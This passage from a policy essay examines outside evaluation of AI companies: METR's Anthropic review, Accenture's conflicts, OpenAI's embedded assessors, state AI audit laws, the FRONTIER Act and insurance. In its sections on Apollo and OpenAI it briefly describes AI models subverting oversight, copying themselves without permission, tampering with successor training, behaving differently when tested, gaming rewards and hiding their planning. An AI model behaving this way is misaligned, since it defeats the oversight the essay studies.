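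SE Gyges's point about size is harder to answer. With half a person-year of work and 15 interviews, METR could analyse the data Anthropic supplied but could not look for records the company might have left out. The October team of six is larger, and the new donations will allow METR to hire more people. But its staff also do other work. They have tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony in September about accidents involving agents.

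### Access or evidence

An evaluator's access helps the public directly only if the evaluator can share what it learns. Anthropic wrote that it wanted evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company itself does. Even if it succeeds, the public will still know less than the evaluators.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued for closing that second gap. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thought it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Nobody has settled how to measure the danger. A company can report good results on tests of its models' behaviour when training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wanted outside investigators to work more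 like scientists, who think of ways things could go wrong, gather evidence and publish it.

She gave three reasons. Competitors could learn from one another's safety methods, which is otherwise hard because they can seldom share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain much less than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a careless one, and a company can safely choose a friendly evaluator.

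Her last reason answers the question of who monitors the monitor. In the fund scandals, each checker relied on reports whose basis it had not examined. When a monitor publishes its evidence, many outsiders can check its work at once, without another official monitor above them. Cotra accepted that outsiders must still trust that the evaluators are not lying about what they saw.

Cotra cited as an example METR's investigation, published in August, of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. METR did not release its prompts or code, but it explained its methods in an appendix. She thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The same isn't true of the November assessment, which METR published six weeks after her essay, because so much of the evidence behind its conclusions is missing.

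Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions. Brinsa reported that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details had commercial value and might help rival developers speed up. The second reason is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing those details could increase it, harming the public as well as Anthropic.

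But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything useful about how Anthropic trains its models, and Anthropic decides where it applies. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. In the pilot, METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant. The approach to transparency it published in October is stricter and lets it disclose any redaction. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

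Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted some redactions in exchange for the report. He also supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full assessment, including the evidence withheld from the public, and ask their own experts whether METR had interpreted the evidence sensibly. If Congress kept the material confidential, Anthropic's rivals need not learn anything. METR could not compel Anthropic to disclose the material, because it has seen only what the company agreed to show it.

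## Evaluators under contract: Accenture at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, a month before it announced METR's access. Accenture is a consulting firm that uses Anthropic's products and sells services built around them. Unlike METR, it takes money from AI companies. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. Several of the evaluators have published their terms, so outsiders can compare them with what the developers promised in September.

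### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks as evaluating models, attacking them deliberately to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. These figures cover capacity in general, so they don't show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Anthropic. But that much money could pay for far more people than METR could spare for its November assessment.

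Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither existed yet. This admission helps readers allow for the conflict of interest, but Accenture still depends on the company it evaluates. Anthropic could have reduced that dependence without waiting for its rivals by paying several years' fees in advance to an outside trustee, who would then pay the evaluator regardless of its findings.

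Accenture has business ties to Anthropic beyond the fee. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. TechInformed reported that the group would include engineers who build Claude into the systems of Accenture's own clients. Accenture also agreed to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of its developers. Stanciuc described the Accenture deployment as the tool's largest.

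A large customer has good reason to want faults found, because it has to live with them, but it would probably rather hear about them privately. If Accenture published a harsh report on Claude, its clients might hesitate to buy the services it sells around Claude.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter whose conditions include that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture fails that condition. It could comply with the letter's ban on payment that depends on the findings by charging a fixed fee, but its income from Claude services would still depend on Claude's reputation, and so on what its evaluators publish. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, for much the same reason.

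The letter's signatories also wanted evaluators to be confident that their funding would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture can absorb the loss of one contract more easily than a small nonprofit can. But if Anthropic ended the evaluation, Accenture would also have to worry about the rest of its business with the company.

Accenture's conflict of interest would do less harm if a donor-funded evaluator examined the same questions and published its own answers. The signatories wanted several evaluators in each company for a similar reason, and asked developers to let the evaluators explain where their conclusions differ.

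### The case for paying evaluators

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it said it wants evaluation to become a functioning industry like larger, established ones, and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. It considers this the right arrangement until the field matures and other ways of paying become promising.

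Apollo's rules bar work where the payment depends on the result and work that would misrepresent its research. They also bar separate grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

Fees have practical advantages. An evaluator funded by fees can hire people without first persuading a donor, and it has less reason to keep donors worried. The field needs more people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, has acknowledged that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

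But Apollo's rules do not remove the hope of another contract. DeAngelo's solution was a monitor with many clients, but there are few frontier developers. In the earlier example, an auditor with equal clients and a 5% chance of exposure needed 41 clients before refusing a dishonest request made financial sense. Only six companies signed the White House Accord. An evaluator that expected £1 million of future profit from each of them would lose £1 million by refusing one, but an average of only £125,000 by giving in, at the same 5% chance of exposure. Refusing would pay only if that chance rose to 40%. An evaluator that charges developers therefore needs much more scrutiny than an ordinary auditor, for example from a second evaluator with access to the same evidence.

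### Why work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the version the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough.

First, some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, the risk depends on the company as well as the model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot tell whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, or how staff respond when it behaves badly. Third, models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Apollo found in earlier work with OpenAI that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects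 what they do.

Apollo's main example is the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which arose long before the final checkpoint, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the example does show that late testing misses some incidents. It is less certain that an embedded team would have noticed this one in time, because OpenAI's own staff already worked inside the company.

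The Frontier Model Forum is more reserved about outside assessments. In a report on how its members use them, it recommended them "where appropriate", to complement a company's own safety work but not replace it. It described three purposes. An assessor can confirm a developer's tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning. It can test the model by different methods, to see whether the developer's conclusions hold up. Or it can supply expertise and staff the developer lacks.

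According to the Forum, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, depending on the model and the risk. A company might reasonably spend less on checking a model that is far from any dangerous threshold, but it would be relying on its own measurement of that distance, which an outsider ought to check.

Still, the Forum described a weakness in outside reviews that embedding could fix. Reviewers who work from documents see how a company intends its safeguards to work, and only at one moment, so they can miss safeguards that fail in practice or get worse over time. An evaluator inside the company can compare the documents with what staff and systems do. But working there also exposes evaluators to the friendliness that some interviewees at the New York Fed blamed for deference to banks.

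### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its pilot assessors, each with a different task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with restricted access to staff |
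| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a company rewards a model for good results, and the model may learn to earn the reward without doing what its makers wanted. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the terms, which let METR set its own priorities within the agreed run, test saved versions of the model, and read records of its training and of the monitoring. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, in which METR would test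 the monitors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms three days before OpenAI's announcement. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff were due to start in early December. They will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts from past runs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

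Transluce can study the internal-only model but cannot publish results about it, so the public learns nothing directly about the kind of model it already knows least about. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some authority over the company, but its members, unlike an outside regulator, belong to the organisation they oversee.

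Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In the Forum's terms, Goodfire is supplying expertise more than checking OpenAI's claims. Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work but was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

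He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down because it thought it could be worth more without the sale. If so, Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay independent. But OpenAI might make another offer, and Goodfire's owners would know that while its staff decided what to publish about OpenAI. The letter's ban on evaluators that a developer owns does not cover those it might buy. A simple safeguard would be to bar a developer from buying its evaluator for a few years after the work ends.

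Choosing four organisations meets part of the letter's call for varied evaluators, but they will seldom check one another's conclusions because their tasks differ. The main exception is misbehaviour during training, which both Apollo and METR will examine.

### Apollo's four claims and two reports

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is two person-years of work, about four times what METR put into its November assessment of Anthropic. The team will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

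Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model were planning subversion, its reasoning would reveal this.

These are much more precise than a general claim that a company is safe, so they partly meet Cotra's objection that evaluators have nothing definite to audit. But the third is hard to test because Apollo has to show that something never happened. Suppose OpenAI's models ran 10 million sessions, and Apollo read 3,000 of them at random and found no subversion. Apollo could be 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 involved subversion, but that could still be almost 10,000 sessions.

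Automated searches can cover many more sessions, but they can detect subversion only if it leaves signs they can recognise. The second and third claims therefore depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan without revealing it, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence.

For the first stage, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo selected public and unreleased models, saved versions from different points in training, and relevant training data and test results. Apollo will also see records of OpenAI's training changes, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. It can run its own tests and speak to researchers who can explain the records. Apollo will publish one report on the incentives in training and another on tests, internal use and detectability, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

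OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is better than the veto Anthropic held over METR's October review, but it will be hard to enforce because damaging facts about an unreleased model are usually confidential too. Apollo's protection is its right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which it calls "meta-transparency".

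Conversations with staff have a stricter rule. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Some rule of this kind makes sense, because employees can be wrong or repeat rumours, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. But a company will be happier to confirm good news than bad. Apollo can overcome a refusal only if it has records that prove the point, and OpenAI also decides which records Apollo sees. As with HSBC's confirmations of Madoff's holdings, a favourable statement from the party under examination is weak evidence.

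### Less than Altman promised

On 12 September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", but the agreements offer less. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee, and Apollo described its access as limited by rules. The published lengths of the first assignments are six weeks and four months.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow tasks, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff discuss problems on Slack before anyone writes a formal document. An evaluator can use selected records to answer the questions it already has, but Slack messages might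 show it problems it had not thought to ask about.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

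Publication is also more restricted than the letter's signatories wanted. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, which goes well beyond the short list of interests in the letter. It can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay has legitimate uses, such as giving a company time to fix a security flaw, but it harms the public more in this field than in most, because a finding about one model is much less useful once the company has replaced it.

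Mowshowitz concluded that the pilot deserved praise because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. The Accord asks each company for an external auditor or evaluator but does not require employee-like access, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have met it. A company can easily replace a voluntary promise with a weaker one, and the only consequence is that people notice.

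### Employees who talk to a monitor

Outside evaluators need to talk to the people who do the work. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information, including contacts with METR. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) took the episode as a sign that the companies still control what outsiders hear when something goes wrong.

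In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three argue that he had tried to follow the existing rules, that the investigation had no precedent, and that OpenAI was writing its policies during it. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable to humans. According to the letter, he had checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood that senior people supported the work.

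Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. According to the letter, she reported this to the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information about new model designs to The Information.

They have an obvious interest in this version of events. OpenAI also has a duty to protect its secrets, and an outside investigation does not entitle employees to share whatever they like. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the dismissals could still discourage others from speaking to evaluators. Employees who do not know which conversations the company allows will avoid the doubtful ones, from which an evaluator is likely to learn most. Korbak and colleagues warned that the remaining staff were now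 afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outside organisations. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, saw the dismissals as evidence of the danger of self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he is likely to sympathise with the researchers.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was one of the four assessors in November. Whether it used the dismissal to limit access is harder to judge, because it might have offered the same limited terms anyway.

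The November rules limit direct contact between employees and assessors. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Neither measure helps an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing, even if the complaint is about OpenAI itself.

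Even an approved employee takes a risk by speaking to an evaluator. Chassang and Padró i Miquel showed that a monitored party can work out who complained from what happens after the complaint. Suppose 200 people know that a team skipped a safety test. If any of them could have spoken to the evaluator, OpenAI can't tell from a published finding who did. If OpenAI has approved only five of them to speak, suspicion falls on those five. Asking OpenAI to attest to the finding has the same effect, before anything is public.

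The open letter does not close this gap. Its signatories wanted evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, but its condition on retaliation protects the evaluators, not the employees who talk to them. Developers could promise in writing not to punish anyone for giving an evaluator truthful information within the evaluator's remit. Evaluators could help by interviewing some staff at random and requesting attestations on routine matters as well as worrying ones, so that neither an interview nor a request reveals that someone has complained.

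## Auditors required or licensed by law, and insurers as an alternative

OpenAI could replace Altman's promise of employee-like access with weaker terms because nobody could enforce the promise. A law can require a developer to hire an auditor, but most of the laws and bills of 2026 still let the developer choose which one.

### Illinois: an audit every year

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a bill, SB 315. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It was the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

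The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. An auditor must check every year whether the company followed its framework and met its related duties, such as publishing reports on new models.

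The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the results. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but it is much less clear whether a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic would. The Act also sets no limit on how long an auditor can serve, and a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor for the next.

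The developer also writes most of the standard that the auditor applies. Its framework must cover certain topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but Illinois does not set the thresholds. An auditor could therefore report truthfully that a company had followed a weak framework. Australian fund operators also wrote their own compliance plans, and the Trio inquiry found that an auditor's approval of a plan meant little. Illinois requires more than approval. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

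The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. This makes theft harder, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a disputed finding months later. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. It protects safety employees who report serious dangers to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list auditors, so an employee who reports directly to the auditor may not have the same protection.

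The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer can keep its redactions. So only the auditor and the company that hired it routinely see everything the auditor found.

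A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which the law applies to a company. Because breaking the framework is a violation, a critical report could help the attorney general bring a case. This gives the auditor's findings some force, but it also gives the developer a reason to prefer an auditor who finds little.

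The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work. Illinois does not license AI auditors under the Act, so it cannot punish one by withdrawing its licence, and the Act does not require any public body to inspect their work. Members of the public cannot sue under it. A developer could still sue its auditor for breach of contract, but a developer that wanted leniency would have no reason to. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. It could reduce the problem of lenient auditing by paying auditors from a similar levy and assigning them at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

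### Private regulators with public licences

Illinois requires an audit but lets developers decide who is fit to do it. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want the state to decide instead. An IVO is a private body that the government licenses to certify AI developers against public safety goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that answer to the government. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes money from philanthropists but not from companies, turned Ball's version into a model bill.

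The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises these proposals but also sets out the case for them. Legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and any detailed rules they write will soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods. Ball's comparison with banking omits the fact that a bank can change its supervisor only by changing its charter, as Countrywide did, while an AI developer could choose among competing IVOs whenever a contract ended.

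A developer might volunteer for verification if the certificate helped it in court. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in this year's session. Connecticut chose a weaker benefit in a law that its governor signed on 27 May 2026 (Boudjalis, *Connecticut’s New AI Law*). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit, but the plaintiff can still win.

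The size of this benefit matters most when the IVO is lenient. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages for accidents, and safety work costing $30 million would halve that. Without a certificate, it does the work because the work saves it $50 million. If a lenient IVO offers complete protection from lawsuits without requiring the work, the developer has no financial reason to do it. If the certificate only cuts the damages it pays by 30%, the work still saves it $35 million, which is more than the work costs. Complete protection would be a good policy if every IVO were strict, since developers would do the work to get it, but developers choose their IVO and can pick a lenient one.

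Credit ratings similarly became valuable to American borrowers once banks' regulators relied on them. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the state's pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The university will have little evidence on whether verified models do less harm, because there will be at most five IVOs and only a few years of lawsuits.

### The FRONTIER Act

A more ambitious bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress. Jay Obernolte of California introduced it in the House in July 2026, and three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. If this Congress ends in January without passing it, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

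The bill's duties would depend on a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor. A developer that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending would also have to retain an IVO.

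The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the IVOs. An applicant would submit its tests and methods, explain how it would keep them up to date, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. A licensed IVO would judge whether a developer's framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. This would close the gap that lets a company in Illinois pass with a weak framework.

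However, the test that the IVO must apply is very hard to use. A developer passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster is an average loss of $1 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than that. But two honest IVOs could easily differ tenfold in their estimates of that 1% chance. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up also varied widely with the method, even though METR could measure past progress. An IVO that wanted to please its client could choose the most favorable estimate without saying anything false.

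The IVO's access would be broader than an Illinois auditor's. Developers would have to give it access to records, systems and staff on request, and it would have to report any important limits on what it saw. At least every six months, it would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. Unlike Anthropic with METR's summary in September, the developer could not edit the text first. The public would get a redacted version, but the Under Secretary could see the full report and review any redaction that she or an attorney general thought too broad.

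An IVO would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary found that the danger remained. Defying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day. An evaluator that METR or Apollo sends into a company today has no comparable legal backing. But the Secretary, as a member of the president's cabinet, might be reluctant to halt a leading American company's work on the word of a private firm.

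The Under Secretary would have to withdraw an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, misled the government about its methods, let those methods become obsolete, or verified a model that turned out not to meet the safety test. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out. This gives it a good reason to report problems early. It could also encourage an IVO to protect itself by reporting every small weakness, and Silicon Valley Bank failed despite a long list of findings.

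The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except claims for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property could not claim, even if the IVO had lied. European law takes nearly the opposite approach to depositaries that lose a fund's assets. The case for immunity is that few firms would verify frontier models if one mistake could bring a claim many times larger than everything they own. But with immunity, the main thing an IVO can lose is its licence.

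The four schemes differ most in what a favourable report is worth and in the state's power over the auditor:

| Scheme | Value of a favourable report to the developer | State's power over the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Helps to show compliance | None specific to AI auditors | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Evidence in civil lawsuits | Approves up to five IVOs | Law since May 2026 |
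| California SB 813 | Protection from some lawsuits | Accreditation by the attorney general | Failed in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Helps to show compliance | Licenses IVOs, can order more assessments, must revoke licences for certain failures | In a House committee in September 2026 |

The federal bill would also restrict state laws on the same subjects, and its sponsors name the Illinois Act among their targets. The Illinois agency can let developers comply with federal rules instead of state ones, if the federal rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

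### Who sets the auditors' standards

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has few generally accepted standards, so the organisations that write the first ones may decide in practice what the law requires. The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the open letter on embedded evaluators, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations.

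Brundage and colleagues proposed a more detailed set of rules in January. They wanted auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to choose their own measures of safety instead of only confirming the company's. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once those assumptions no longer held, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They also wanted an accreditation scheme with several grades of auditor, and independent research into how good the audits were. Their co-authors included people from METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom, who know the work but whose organisations would gain from a law that required more auditing.

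The FRONTIER Act would adopt some of this. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding, and would have seven days to file a new report after concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Congress's watchdog, the GAO, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, which is part of the job Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to do. Giving that assessment to a different IVO would resemble the colleges' repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill does not require her to choose a different one.

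Neither Illinois nor the federal bill limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. The Under Secretary could add a limit when setting the details of the bill's conflict-of-interest rules, but it would be hard to meet. If three IVOs shared six developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. With six IVOs, each would have a single client. More competition among IVOs would therefore make each one more dependent on the developers it judged, unless it found other work.

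### Insurance instead of a hired referee

AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually both select and pay the IVOs that certify them, so a strict IVO would lose business. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would then have to judge how dangerous each developer was, and would risk their own capital if they judged badly.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for accidents costing up to $1 billion. If nobody inspects the developer, the chance of an accident that uses up the whole cover is 2% a year. Inspection costs $3 million and cuts that chance to 1%, saving an average of $10 million a year in claims, so the insurer inspects even though the developer chose it and pays it. An IVO that is immune from lawsuits would save nothing on claims by doing the same inspection. A developer can still shop around for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that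 charges too little for a dangerous client loses its own money.

The insurer resembles Diamond's banker, whose depositors did not need to watch her because she lost money when her loans failed. People who might suffer from an AI accident would not need to read the insurer's inspection reports, because the insurer would bear the losses from its own carelessness. They would only need to know that it could pay. But Diamond's banker also needed many independent borrowers and enough to lose to make checking them worthwhile. An insurer of frontier developers would have trouble meeting either condition.

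The insurer would have very few clients. If it insured six developers on the terms above, with a 1% annual chance of an accident at each, it would face at least one $1 billion claim in about 6% of years. At a premium of $15 million each, one claim would use up more than 11 years of premiums from all six. The insurer could survive this with enough capital or by sharing the risk with other insurers, but either would raise the price of cover.

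Accidents might also happen together, because developers train their models in similar ways and an attack that works on one model may work on others. If accidents were independent, two or more developers would have one in the same year only about once in 700 years. If they always struck all six developers at once, the insurer would owe $6 billion about once a century. Diamond's bank lost its advantage when its loans tended to go bad together, and an insurer of AI developers would have the same problem.

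The largest harms would be far beyond what any insurer could pay. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion of capital, and an extra inspection costing $100 million would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.8%. The inspection would save the public an average of $200 million, twice its cost. But it would save the insurer only $10 million, because the insurer can lose no more than $5 billion, so the insurer would not pay for it. Insurance therefore gives the weakest incentive against the disasters that worry Amodei most, and none against a disaster that destroyed the courts and markets through which an insurer would have to pay.

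Insurers may also be unwilling to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding these risks from their policies, and suggested that governments buying frontier AI should insist on explicit cover. A law requiring insurance would accomplish little if nobody sold it or if policies excluded the worst cases. A public body would also have to check that insurers held enough capital. Insurance regulators already do this, and it is much easier than checking whether a frontier model is safe.

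Under American law, each nuclear plant's operator buys private insurance, and all the operators must contribute to a second fund after a large accident. A similar fund for AI would still cover losses only up to a limit, but it would make developers pay for one another's disasters. That would give them a financial reason to want strict monitors at their rivals, and they know better than any insurer what those monitors should look for.

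### What a licence is worth

IVO supporters can answer that a verifier also has something at stake. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that approved an unsafe developer could lose its licence, and with it all of its clients. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants competing verifiers that are "accountable for real-world outcomes" and that the government can rely on. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, an approach that would leave room for methods to change.

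That threat is strong only if the licence is valuable and the government is likely to discover bad work. Suppose an IVO expects $50 million of future profit from its licence, including $10 million from a developer that threatens to leave unless the IVO approves its weak framework. If the IVO refuses, it loses $10 million. If it approves the framework and there is a 5% chance that the government finds out and revokes the licence, it loses $2.5 million on average. Refusing is more profitable only when that chance is above 20%. The Under Secretary could raise the chance by ordering frequent repeat assessments before anything went wrong, but the bill lets her decide how many to order.

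Competition also reduces what a licence is worth. Diamond's banker stayed careful because she had profit to lose, and IVOs that compete hard on price would have little. Connecticut's limit of five may help by making each licence worth more. But when few firms hold a licence, it is hard to withdraw one, as with New Zealand's supervisors, because the remaining firms might not have the staff to take on more clients.

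Lawmakers could combine licences with insurance by having the insurer choose and pay the IVO. The insurer would want a strict IVO, because it loses money when a dangerous developer passes. The developer could no longer influence the IVO by choosing or paying it, and the state could still withdraw the licence of an IVO that did poor work. This would improve monitoring for accidents that an insurer can afford to cover. For larger accidents, the insurer would still pay for too little checking, so the government would have to order and fund the rest.
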